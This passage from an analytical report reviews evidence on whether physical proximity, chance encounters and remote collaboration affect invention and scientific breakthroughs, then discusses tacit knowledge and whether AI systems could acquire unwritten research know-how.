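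The journal's July issue lists no reply from Moretti to the criticisms. According to Wiebe's post, Moretti never responded to a July 2023 email about the study of movers, but he later refereed the comment and gave useful feedback.

*Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) reports that top inventors who move to an area raise the productivity of inventors already there. It predicts the moves partly from state taxes, because top inventors may choose where to live for tax reasons unrelated to local research. This approach avoids the errors in Moretti's code, but it assumes that taxes affect local inventors only through the people who move in. That assumption may fail, because a state that attracts top inventors may also attract their employers.

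Even if large clusters do make inventors more productive, proximity may not be essential. *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, by Giroud, Liu and Mueller, reports robust evidence of spillovers between clusters in different parts of the country. If an inventor in Austin benefits from the growth of a cluster in Boston, then some of a cluster's benefits don't require working in it.

### Chance encounters in Silicon Valley

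Cluster size is a crude measure of contact, because an inventor may never meet most people in their cluster. Atkin and colleagues came much closer to measuring contact in their smartphone study. They located about 51,500 workers at 18,360 offices of patenting companies between September 2016 and November 2017. They counted a meeting whenever workers from two buildings each spent at least ten minutes in the same square, about the size of a city block, during the same half hour. Three people from one company and two from another in the same coffee shop would count as six meetings, whether or not anyone spoke.

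As the opening section described, the researchers predicted each pair of firms' meetings from those of neighbouring businesses in unrelated industries. For example, a medical-equipment designer near Apple and a caterer near Google have no professional reason to meet. If their paths often cross anyway, the layout of the area probably brings Apple and Google workers together too. They also excluded neighbours' meetings within 5 kilometres of either company. Otherwise, a café that opened between two offices because their engineers liked to meet there could have distorted the result.

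Nearby companies cite each other's patents more than distant ones do. When Atkin and colleagues accounted for meetings, the link between distance and citations shrank by 62%, so distance seems to matter largely because it makes meetings rarer. This is the best evidence so far that physical presence helps people who have no joint project.

They also tried to find out whether planned or accidental meetings were responsible. During the working day, neighbours often cross paths in places suitable for business meetings, while at night and at weekends they are more likely to do so in parks, supermarkets and apartment buildings. If planned meetings caused the effect and worked differently from accidental ones, the results of predictions based on working hours should have differed from those based on evenings and weekends, but they were similar. The researchers conclude that they are measuring the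 value of chance encounters, although they doubt that many of these involve strangers. More likely, someone waiting for coffee runs into a former classmate who now works at another firm.

Atkin and colleagues estimate that removing a quarter of meetings would reduce citations by 8%. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Role of Chance Encounters in Silicon Valley Innovation* mistakenly attributes that loss to removing all chance encounters. Atkin and colleagues also give rough estimates for remote work. If a quarter of office workers stayed at home permanently, meetings would fall by 17% and citations by 5%. If half did, meetings would fall by 35% and citations by 12%. These figures assume that people at home would not make extra efforts to see others.

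The study can't show that meetings produce more inventions. An engineer who hears about a neighbour's patent over coffee may cite it instead of an equally useful one from Texas, and the estimate would look the same as if the meeting had led to a new invention. Atkin and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think new knowledge is the more plausible explanation because applicants must by law report all the relevant earlier work they know about.

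### When bars and offices closed

In *Bar Talk*, the economist Michael Andrews tested whether encounters affect how much people invent by studying state bans on alcohol, which closed saloons where people often met. The bans came in the years around national Prohibition, which began in 1920. Many counties had already chosen to go dry, so a state ban closed the saloons in the remaining counties and changed little in the dry ones. Patenting in the previously wet counties fell by 8 to 18% a year relative to the dry counties. The fall was smaller among women, who seldom went to saloons, which makes it less likely that the bans reduced patenting simply by damaging the local economy.

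The loss was greatest in the first three years, and patenting then recovered. People seem to have found other places to meet and other people to talk to, because they went on to patent with new partners and in new fields. Atkin and colleagues likewise describe the result as a change in the direction of innovation as well as a decline. If inventors can work around the loss of their meeting places within a few years, that loss slows discovery for a while but doesn't create a lasting bottleneck.

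In *Are Cities Losing Innovation Advantages?*, Gaetani, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how the pandemic affected densely populated places, which had previously produced the most novel patents. They used all US patent applications from 2011 to 2021 and measured novelty by counting the pairs of words in each application that had never appeared together in an earlier US patent granted since 1976. For each small area and year, they then took the novelty score that only the top 1% of applications exceeded.

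Before the pandemic, an area with 2.7 times the population density (one unit on a logarithmic scale) had a score about 221 word pairs higher. In 2020 and 2021 this advantage shrank by 41 word pairs, or 18.5%. With a cutoff at the top 5% instead, it shrank by 22.9%. The advantage had been stable in the years before the pandemic, so the decline did not just continue an earlier trend. Dense places kept their advantage in the number of patent applications, and the novelty of a typical application was unaffected. Gaetani and colleagues infer that online tools worked well enough for ordinary inventions but could not replace the unplanned conversations behind the most unusual ones.

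Smartphone records give this explanation some support. Restaurant visits fell more in dense places, and more people there worked from home. When the researchers controlled for these changes, the estimated effect shrank by a third to two thirds. However, places where people stopped going out probably differed in other ways that year. Also, an application filed in the spring of 2020 usually describes work done before the lockdowns.

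The result also depends on measuring novelty in absolute terms. If a dense city with a score of 1,500 and a small town with a score of 500 both lose 10%, the gap between them shrinks from 1,000 to 900, even though both declined by the same proportion. When Gaetani and colleagues measured percentage changes, they found no significant difference between dense and sparse places. They defend the absolute measure by arguing that losing chance encounters should mainly affect the extreme top of the range. Although a separate test of whether individual patents were exceptionally novel agreed with their main result, the claim that cities lost a fifth of their advantage is less robust than it sounds.

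Gaetani and colleagues call the loss temporary and don't expect online communication to replace cities for long. Their data end in 2021, so this is a forecast. They expect dense cities to recover because people will return to meeting in them, whereas inventors recovered after the saloons closed without getting their old meeting places back.

### Patents and citations as measures of discovery

All of these studies measure discovery through patents, which record only the inventions that someone thought worth claiming. A new method for training a language model may be published in a paper or kept secret by a company, and in either case it might not appear in patent data. Companies also patent for legal and commercial reasons. If large firms with many patent lawyers tend to be in large clusters, those clusters will appear more inventive than they are.

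Patent citations are an imperfect record of who learned from whom. Examiners added 22% of the citations in the Silicon Valley study, and inventors may never have heard of the patents that examiners cited. When Atkin and colleagues kept only the applicants' own citations, the estimated effect of meetings fell by a little over 20% but remained clear. They also point to surveys in which citations roughly matched inventors' accounts of what they had learned from others.

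Counting new word pairs is useful because it doesn't depend on whether anyone cites a patent. But it could pick up unusual wording as well as unusual ideas, so Gaetani and colleagues checked it against later citations. Patents in the top tenth for novelty were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be among the 5% most cited than those in the bottom three tenths. That difference is substantial because so few patents reach the top 5%, although most highly novel patents don't reach it either.

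The answer depends on the measure. By patent count, large clusters help prolific inventors, and the pandemic did not particularly harm dense places. By quality, the average patent from a large cluster is slightly worse, and the pandemic reduced dense places' lead in novelty. Both quality findings can be true because Wiebe measured the average patent, while Gaetani and colleagues measured the best 1 to 5%, and a city could produce many routine patents along with a few exceptional ones. If contact matters mainly for the exceptional ones, an elasticity based on patent counts could miss much of the value of contact, even if the elasticity proved to be causal.

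## Do teams that work apart make fewer breakthroughs?

If contact matters mainly for exceptional work, researchers in different cities might publish as many papers together as those who share a building, but fewer breakthroughs. Citation counts can't reliably identify breakthroughs, because a useful refinement of an old method can collect as many citations as a new idea. Most studies of remote teams therefore use the disruption score, which depends on what else people cite when they cite a paper.

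### The disruption score

The score assumes that a breakthrough makes earlier work less relevant. Researchers who build on a paper that changed their field tend to cite it without citing the papers it drew on. When they build on a modest improvement, they usually cite the older work too. The formula is

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

where n_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and n_k is the number that cite a reference but not the paper. The result lies between −1 and 1.

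Suppose the engineer and the statistician from the opening section publish their work on the order of training text, and their paper has two references. Over the next five years, ten papers cite their paper, one of its references, or both. Five cite only their paper, two cite it with a reference, and three cite only a reference. The score is (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3. If two had cited only their paper and five had cited it with a reference, the score would be −0.3.

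Most real scores are close to zero because many papers cite well-known references without citing the new paper. If one of the engineer's two references is a classic, another 90 papers might cite it without citing hers. Her score would then fall from 0.3 to 3/100 = 0.03, even though the citations to her paper haven't changed. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, which puts it in the top 1%. The 2001 human genome paper scores only −0.017, which puts it in the bottom 6%.

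There is some evidence that the score measures what it should. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) cites an earlier check in which Nobel-winning papers ranked on average among the 2% most disruptive, while review articles, which summarise existing work, ranked near the bottom.

### What happens as distance grows

Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, calculated disruption scores for 20 million papers published between 1960 and 2020 and 4 million patents filed between 1976 and 2020. They called a team onsite if all its members were in the same city and remote if they were not. They counted a paper or patent as disruptive if its score was above zero. As the average distance between team members rose from zero to more than 600 kilometres, the share of disruptive papers fell from 28% to 22%, and the share of disruptive patents fell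 from 67% to 55%.

Awkward meeting times are probably not the main reason. Among papers, the share dropped to 24% even for remote teams within a single time zone, and to 22% for teams spread across several.

More than a fifth of papers score above zero, so that is a lenient threshold for a breakthrough. Lin and colleagues also counted papers that introduced a new scientific concept, which is much rarer and can be measured without citations. Onsite teams did this in 0.40% of their papers and remote teams in 0.32%.

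These comparisons mix the effect of distance with other differences between the teams. Remote teams are larger, their members are more senior, and such teams have become more common over the decades while disruptive papers have become rarer. Lin and colleagues therefore added controls one step at a time. Without controls, a remote team's paper was 4.8 percentage points less likely to be disruptive. Controlling for team size and whether the paper appeared after 2000 reduced the gap to 2.6 points. When they also compared each scientist's remote papers with their own onsite papers, the gap fell to 1.5 points. Adding controls for seniority, the mix of disciplines and the strength of ties within the team reduced it to 0.9 points. With all the controls, the predicted chance of a disruptive paper is 20.4% for a team in one city and 19.5% for a team spread over more than 600 kilometres.

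Most of the gap in disruptive patents between remote and on-site teams seems to come from which inventors work remotely, rather than from distance itself. After allowing for team size, period and field, remote teams' patents were still 5.8 percentage points less likely to be disruptive. Comparing patents by the same inventor cut the gap to 0.5 points. With full controls, the predicted chance that a patent is disruptive falls from 58.2% to 56.5% over the same range of distances.

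A gap of 0.9 points is small even if distance causes all of it. About a third of the papers came from remote teams, so bringing each of those teams together in one city would raise the number of disruptive papers by about 1.4%. By this measure, automated researchers would gain little merely from not having to work at a distance.

The calculation assumes that each remote team would still have formed if its members had needed to live in the same city. Often they would have had to work alone or with a less suitable partner. Comparing remote teams with onsite teams can't measure what they would have lost.

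### Who helps to conceive the research

Lin and colleagues think remote teams produce less disruptive work because their members seldom develop ideas together. "We can divide many things, but not ideas," Lingfei Wu said, as quoted in Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023). To test this explanation, the researchers collected statements describing each author's contribution to 89,575 papers in four journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. They found 21,373 scientists who had worked in both onsite and remote teams. These scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of their onsite papers but only 51% of their remote ones. When working remotely, they were also less likely to help write the paper or analyse the data, but about equally likely to perform the experiments.

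Team size explains part of the 12-point difference. In a team of two, about 90% of the members help conceive the research, but in a team of ten about 40% do. With team size, field and period held constant, the difference shrinks to 5.4 points. The gap also shrinks for pairs of scientists who worked together both onsite and remotely. They jointly conceived the research in 33.5% of onsite papers and 28.3% of remote ones, but with controls the gap is 2 points.

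Even the smaller differences may arise because some remote coauthors join after someone else has had the idea. A chemist who already has an idea may look for someone in another city with the right instrument to test it. That person then appears as a remote coauthor who conceived nothing, but only because the project started before they joined. They might conceive most of the research in their own laboratory. Comparing one scientist's remote and onsite papers can't separate this effect from a real difficulty in thinking together at a distance.

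Remote work may be worst for junior researchers. Two members of an onsite team had about a 34% chance of conceiving the research together, however different their citation records were. In remote teams, the chance was 33% for members with equal records but fell to 23% when one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. Lin and colleagues conclude that onsite teams give newcomers more opportunity to shape the research, but acknowledge that the onsite figure may partly reflect students publishing with their supervisors.

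### Did the penalty reverse after 2010?

Carl Benedikt Frey, one of the three researchers behind this study, also worked with Chen and colleagues on a more optimistic one. They used the same database of papers, from 1961 to 2020, and found that the penalty for working apart disappeared in the 2010s.

Their sample contains nearly 13 million teams. They defined a team as a fixed set of authors, so adding or losing one person creates a new team. A team counted as distributed if any member worked at a different institution from the others. A team counted as disruptive in a given year if the average score of its papers was in the top 10% for the whole period, which is a much stricter test than a score above zero.

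Colocated teams were disruptive 12.2% of the time and distributed teams 6.9%. Most of that gap came from differences between fields and years, and it shrank to 2 percentage points among teams in the same field and year. When Chen and colleagues compared the same team before and after someone moved to another institution, the gap fell to 0.6 points. VoxEU's *Disrupting science* says that splitting a team lowers its chance of a breakthrough by around 2 points, which matches the comparison between different teams. Within the same team, there was no clear loss in the first two years after a split, but there was a loss of 2 to 3 points in the third and fourth.

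In a breakdown by period, distributed teams did worse before 1990, in the 1990s and in the 2000s. In the 2010s they did slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance. From 2015 the advantage was statistically significant.

Chen and colleagues think better tools caused the change, since Zoom, Google Drive and Slack all appeared in the early 2010s. As evidence, they show that working apart did less harm to teams in countries with more broadband. Their estimates imply a penalty of 1 point where nobody has broadband, falling to zero at about 0.6 subscriptions per person. That is roughly the highest level in their data, so broadband could explain why the penalty disappeared but not why it reversed. The broadband result is also only weakly significant.

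To explain the reversal, the researchers looked at where people moved. After 2010, but not before, teams did better when a member moved to a higher-ranked university. The researchers suggest that this member picks up ideas from new colleagues and can now easily pass them on to the old team. If so, the split team benefits from having local colleagues in two places. In-person contact would still matter, but some of it could happen outside the team.

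### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the regressions by Lin and colleagues, the penalty for working apart shrank for papers from 1.3 points before 2000 to 0.8 points afterwards. They treated the years after 2000 as one period, so the penalty could have persisted in the 2000s and disappeared in the 2010s. For patents, the penalty did not shrink.

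The studies also compare different kinds of team. Chen and colleagues can compare a team with itself only if exactly the same authors published together in more than one year, which is true of 13% of teams. In over 70% of the cases where a team's status changed, it went from colocated to distributed, so its members already knew each other and had usually worked at the same institution before anyone left. The results suggest that an established team can keep working well after its members separate, but they don't show that strangers in two cities can work together equally well. In contrast, many of the remote teams in the study by Lin and colleagues had never worked in the same place.

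The two studies also define working apart differently. The University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University are in the same city, so Lin and colleagues count a team with members at both as onsite. Chen and colleagues count it as distributed, even though its members could easily meet in person. Counting such teams as distributed would make the penalty for distance look smaller.

Another difficulty is that a paper lists where its authors worked when they published it. If two colleagues conceived an idea in person and did most of the work before one changed jobs, their paper would count as distributed. Chen and colleagues tried to limit this problem by leaving out the social sciences and humanities, where publication is slow.

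The result for 2015 onwards is the only significant evidence of a reversal, and it depends on the newest papers, which have had the least time to collect citations. Comparing papers from the same year removes any bias that affects all new papers equally, but the newest papers' scores are still less settled than those of older papers. There is reasonable evidence that the penalty faded for established teams, but much weaker evidence that distance became an advantage.

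### Citation inflation

Both studies rely on a score that can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of ideas. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, point out that the average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. A longer reference list is more likely to include a classic, which raises n_k and pushes the score towards zero, as in the engineer's example.

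Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli later found a good natural comparison in the journal *PNAS*, which from 2011 published some articles in print and longer ones only online, but reviewed both in the same way. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) compared 18,644 of these articles. The online articles had 57 references on average, against 41 for the printed ones, and their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero. The difference in references accounted for the entire gap in scores.

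Petersen and colleagues suspect that almost anything that has grown over time will appear to reduce disruption, and they give distance between collaborators as an example. The average distance between coauthors rose from under 100 kilometres to nearly 1,000 during the period that Lin and colleagues studied. Lin and colleagues controlled for time only by whether a paper appeared before or after 2000, so they treated papers from 2001 and 2019 as coming from the same period. They did not control for the length of the reference list. Some of the remaining 0.9 points could therefore come from a trend over time unrelated to distance.

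Petersen and colleagues concede that the study avoids the main bias, because it uses only whether the score is above or below zero. n_k can't turn a positive score into a negative one, no matter how many papers cite a classic. But longer reference lists can still change the sign. Suppose the engineer had added one more reference, and two of the five papers that cited only her work had also cited that one. Those two would count towards n_j, and the top of the formula would change from 5 − 2 = 3 to 3 − 4 = −1. Her paper would no longer be disruptive, even though the later papers used it in the same way.

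Chen and colleagues' top-10% measure depends on the size of the score, so it is more exposed to citation inflation. But their design is better protected because it compares papers from the same field and year and follows the same authors. Citation inflation would bias their results mainly if teams wrote longer or shorter reference lists once they worked apart.

Missing data can also distort the score. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't show later papers citing those references, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as someone cites it. These gaps are more common in older records, from a time when more teams worked in one place. Some critics argue that the gaps explain why science as a whole seems to have become less disruptive. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the decline remains after removing every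 paper without references. They add that the critics' dataset includes 456 *For Dummies* guides, which usually don't cite anything. Their reply makes the long-term decline more credible, but it doesn't settle the comparison between onsite and remote teams, where the remaining difference is small enough for modest biases to create or hide it.

### Meeting a new partner

Experiments avoid most of these problems because the researchers decide who meets whom. In the Harvard experiment from the opening section, Boudreau and colleagues invited scientists interested in a medical imaging grant to one of three evening events. The organisers randomly assigned each of the 402 participants to a room of about 30 to 40 people. In each room, half stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked around, and then they swapped.

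The 75% increase in a pair's chance of applying together comes from only about eight extra partnerships. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, when about 11 would have been expected to do so anyway. The increase is borderline statistically significant.

Time in the same room must have added something to written information, because people who had been in different rooms could easily read about each other. Afterwards, every participant received a booklet with the names, contact details and posters of everyone who had attended on any of the three evenings, and Harvard also had a searchable online directory of its medical researchers. The conversation may have made the difference, or people may simply remember a face better than a page in a booklet. The estimated effect of sharing a room was about a third as large as that of working in the same hospital.

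*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) followed the participants' publications for six years and used data from electronic badges that recorded who interacted with whom at the events. Scientists who interacted and shared some interests went on to write an estimated 1.2 more papers together. Those from the same field wrote fewer papers together and cited each other less, perhaps because they saw each other as rivals.

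The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. An extra 1.2 papers seems too large to take at face value, because any two faculty members at Harvard Medical School have only a 0.06% chance of publishing together in a given year, according to Boudreau and colleagues.

The follow-up and the original experiment seem to conflict because they grouped researchers differently. In the original, the effect was strongest among pairs working in the same clinical area, who made up 11 of the 19 same-room partnerships and 9 of the 33 between people in different rooms. Boudreau and colleagues took the clinical area from the problem each person proposed to work on, while Lane and colleagues defined a field by education and training. The best partners may be people who care about the same problem but know different things about it, like the engineer and the statistician.

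Chen and colleagues cite a study by Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, who found that scientists in two places collaborated more when travel between them became cheaper. Cheaper flights could help someone meet a new partner or visit an existing one, so this evidence supports the value of meeting in general, not specifically of a first meeting.

### Having ideas over video

Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav tested whether partners think of fewer ideas when they can't meet in person. They recruited 1,490 people at a telecommunications company with sites in five countries, according to a summary from Nature Asia. They randomly paired them, either face to face or by video call, and asked each pair to think of new products and choose one to submit to the company. The pairs who met in person had more ideas, and more creative ones.

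Medical Xpress (2022) reports that the researchers excluded a group of engineers in Poland. The engineers had met in a hotel conference room and ignored many of the instructions, partly because they were preoccupied with the coffee and cookies.

Brucks thinks that people on video calls concentrate on the screen, which narrows their thinking. She advises people to turn off the camera when looking for ideas, so they can walk around and let their eyes wander. If she is right, two people in different cities could avoid the problem by talking on the phone. Other explanations have less support, because the pairs on video talked as much and trusted each other as much as the pairs who met in person.

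Pairs on video chose ideas at least as well as pairs who met in person, and Scientific American reports that the quality of the final idea was the same in both groups. That makes the experiment less worrying for discovery than its main result suggests. A small research team can usually pursue only one or two ideas at a time, so a longer list of ideas helps only if the best idea on it is better, or if the team returns to the list later.

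Brucks told CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, that the loss will probably not fade as people get used to video software, because it also appeared in a real company. This seems to conflict with the finding that the penalty for distributed teams disappeared in the 2010s, but the experiment compares single conversations, while the disruption score reflects everything a team did before it published. Members of a distributed team can work out an idea in person at a conference or during a visit, then use video for the months of work that follow.

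### Starting a collaboration and running one

Meeting in person seems to matter more for starting a collaboration than for running it. Some scientists found new partners through a single evening in the same room, and the effects still showed in their publications years later. Once people are working together, distance seems to make little difference to how disruptive their papers are. Among the American scientists who lost a star coauthor, those who had worked at the same institution as the star were also set back no more than the others.

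Boudreau and colleagues make a similar distinction. Choosing a partner requires information that is hard to get from a distance, such as what someone is currently interested in, whether they have time and whether they are pleasant to work with. Once they are working together, partners mainly need to coordinate, which is easier to do remotely.

Lane and colleagues describe an example of this. In 2013 William Earnshaw, a cell biologist in Edinburgh, happened to hear a conference talk by two researchers from Massachusetts who were building computer models of chromosomes. He realised that his laboratory's methods could improve their models and spoke to them afterwards. The three laboratories worked together across the Atlantic and published the result in *Science* in 2018.

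In-person contact continues to help in two ways after a collaboration has started. One is that it helps people form ideas together. The video experiment found that people produced clearly fewer ideas over video. The study of 20 million papers also suggests that distance hinders forming ideas together, but its evidence is weaker because scientists may join remote projects after someone else has had the idea.

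The other is training newcomers. In the study by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, software engineers got less feedback when they sat apart, even though they already belonged to the same team. Joint idea work between junior and senior authors also fell in remote teams. Together, these findings suggest that working apart does fairly little harm to experienced researchers and that much of the harm falls on newcomers. In the German dismissals, likewise, losing good professors harmed PhD students but not the remaining professors. A study that measures only a team's current papers would miss this harm, which may not appear until the newcomers lead their own projects.

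Experiments provide less evidence on tacit knowledge and trust. Lane and colleagues found that interacting pairs with a moderate overlap in interests took up about twice as many of each other's research topics, measured by the keywords on their later papers. This shows that knowledge spread, but keywords can't reveal whether someone learned a skill that their partner had never written down. The equal trust between pairs in the video experiment followed a single short task, so it is weak evidence of whether two people would trust each other after months of failed experiments.

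For automated research, the difficulty of finding the right partner therefore matters more than distance. The Harvard scientists had a directory and a booklet, but an evening in the same room still seems to have led some of them to partners they would otherwise have missed. A company running thousands of AI researchers would still need a way to work out which of them should work together, even though it would not need to put them in a room.

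## What research knowledge is unwritten, and can an AI system acquire it?

Before AI systems can copy tacit knowledge to one another, one of them has to acquire it. How hard that is depends on why the knowledge is unwritten. For example, someone may be keeping it secret, or it may be a skill nobody can put into words.

### Three reasons for not writing something down

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started in *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example, in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist coordinates many small muscle movements without being able to list them, and may have a wrong theory of how balancing works. Similarly, medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they can't recognise it in a patient until they have practised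 at the bedside.

Polanyi also describes an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after some of the syllables. People began to anticipate the shocks, but they named the wrong syllables when asked which ones came before a shock. They had learned a pattern from examples without being able to state it.

AI models also learn from examples, so they may be able to acquire knowledge that its holder can't explain. A doctor who can't say how she recognised a disease still leaves a record of the diagnosis and the patient's symptoms. Given enough such records, a model might learn to make the same diagnosis.

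Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent decades studying physicists, divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. He explains them more informally in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book.

- *Relational* knowledge is unwritten for no deep reason. Someone is keeping a secret, or doesn't realise what the other person needs to be told.
- *Somatic* knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks science could describe it in principle.
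- *Collective* knowledge comes only from living in a community. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, for example, but Collins thinks it can't judge how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. He sees no way to write such knowledge down, at least for the foreseeable future.

All three kinds of knowledge feel the same to a learner, who gets each by spending time with someone who has it. So a study showing that researchers need contact doesn't show which kind they were missing. The distinction matters for AI because a system needs only a better record to acquire relational knowledge, but may need something like membership of a community to acquire collective knowledge.

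Turner (2013) disputes the collective category in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, arguing that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by interacting, not that a group holds knowledge of its own. If Turner is right, an AI system would need access to enough of those interactions, which is a more practical problem.

### Lasers and sapphire

The best-known evidence that scientists need contact with each other comes from the TEA laser, a high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory first operated in 1968 and announced in 1970. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Much had already been written about the laser, and several people had tried to build one from written sources alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded. The successful laboratories had all learned from people who already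 had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between laboratories.

One problem was the length of a wire. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The wire from there to the top of the laser was too long, which gave it too much inductance (opposition to rapid changes in current), and the laser didn't work. People who had visited a working laboratory copied its metal frame, which held the capacitor close to the laser. Collins and Thorne write in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026) that these people could succeed without knowing why the frame mattered. The explanation became widely understood and written down only later.

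Experts could also pass on unnecessary requirements. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a fourth had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. But the British laboratories were competing. They seldom turned visitors away, though some answered questions without volunteering anything, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little.

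Most of this knowledge was relational. Someone could have written down the length of the wire if they had known it mattered and wanted to help. The study supports the need for contact more than for physical presence, since some of the help came by telephone. Even contact wasn't strictly necessary, because Collins accepts that a laboratory could have reinvented the laser independently.

Meeting in person seems to have mattered more in a later case. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made from a material with a high quality factor, or Q, meaning that its vibrations die away slowly. For about 20 years, a group in Moscow had reported Q values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian results. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes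 how a group in Glasgow repeated them.

The Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it, without success. When they emailed him, he replied that he had checked his notebooks and the crystal wasn't as good as he had said. They carried on because watching him work had convinced them that he was careful and honest. They measured a Q of over 100 million during his next visit, in June 1999. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

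The experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread, set it vibrating and time how long the vibrations last. The thread needs grease where it touches the crystal. The Moscow group had published this and mentioned pork fat, but no one could describe the right amount precisely. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow group found that only some people's skin was suitable.

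He also had habits that anyone could have written down. He used much shorter threads than the Glasgow group and saved time by pumping out less air for trial runs. Above all, he kept making tiny adjustments for days after getting a result that the group would have accepted as final, and the group's leader said they had mainly learned patience.

Collins proposed that scientists publish how hard an experiment was. A paper might report that the first success took 17 months and 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs. Readers would know how long to persist before doubting the result or themselves. Scientists rarely include such details, but an AI system that runs experiments on a computer could record them automatically.

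The visits were probably the quickest way to learn the method, but not the only one. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian result independently, using a tungsten wire.

### What AI researchers haven't written down

Much of the unwritten knowledge in AI research is like the length of the laser's wire. For example, researchers know which ideas their team has tried and abandoned, but they get little credit for writing up failures. One AI researcher Forethought interviewed expected AI workers to log every experiment, including why they ran it and what they learned. That would turn a lot of relational knowledge into codified knowledge.

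Debugging habits are harder to record, partly because the worst errors may not be in the code. The interviewees pointed out that someone can misunderstand a question, run an experiment on it and only realise from the results that the question was misguided. They disagreed about how much time such mistakes waste. One thought experiments would go only 5% faster without them, while two others thought two to five times faster.

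Researchers must also judge which results from small models will hold for large ones. One interviewee's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. It may do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2, but it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Someone who tested it only on small models might have abandoned one of the field's most useful methods.

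This judgement is part of research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that producing ideas would be easy and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad ones. A PhD student said this might be hard to learn because most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but models tend to learn what is typical.

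In *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 Interconnects essay, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes taste as growing out of messy work, in which researchers look through their data, build intuitions and sometimes commit to a large training run because of a feeling they can't shake off. His team found that a small dataset meant to teach a model to follow instructions also improved its maths and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find, because nobody could have reached it by steadily improving a score.

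It isn't clear how much better than today's researchers anyone could be at choosing experiments. One of Forethought's interviewees argued that experimental results are too noisy for anyone to do much better than competent people already do. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, in which case choosing better could matter enormously.

Very little of this knowledge is bodily, since AI researchers do nearly all their work at a keyboard. Some of it may be collective. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a competent-looking paper by a physics professor who claimed that the standard detectors couldn't work. The physicists decided not to read it closely, partly because of its style and because they had never heard of the author or the journal. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking within small groups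 of experts, and that language models don't have access to those conversations.

AI researchers must make similar judgements, for example about whose results they can trust. But they can often check a result by running the method themselves, and whether a new training method reduces a model's errors doesn't depend on its inventor's reputation. Collective knowledge therefore seems less important for finding out whether an idea works than for deciding whether it would be a worthwhile improvement.

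### Learning from records

Suppose an AI company wants a model to recognize when a training run is about to collapse, as the statistician can. He can't explain what he sees, but his computer has recorded most of what he saw and did. The company could do the following.

1. Collect the error curve from each of his past runs, along with the code, his chat messages and transcripts of any meetings about it.
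2. Train the model to predict, from what he knew at each moment, whether he would stop the run.
3. Let some of the runs that he would have stopped continue, and record whether they recover.
4. Train the model on those outcomes too, and test it on runs from a later project.

The third step is easy to overlook. When the statistician stops a run, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had continued. A model that only imitated him would copy his mistakes, and they would go undiscovered.

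This would capture relational knowledge and some judgement that he can't put into words, but only if the relevant information is in the records. A remark made over lunch won't be in them unless someone records it. Companies may also have better records of routine work than of how ideas arise, particularly if remote teams mostly divide up well-defined tasks.

Collins and Thorne accept that a language model could in principle join a community of experts and learn from their conversations, as Collins did during 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. They think the model would still lack the general physics training those experts had before they specialised. They also worry that if models learned from speech in general, nobody could control what they picked up, whereas scientists are careful about whom they listen to. Control is less of a problem for an AI company that trains a model on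 its own researchers' meetings, because those researchers are already a closed group of experts.

### Learning by doing research

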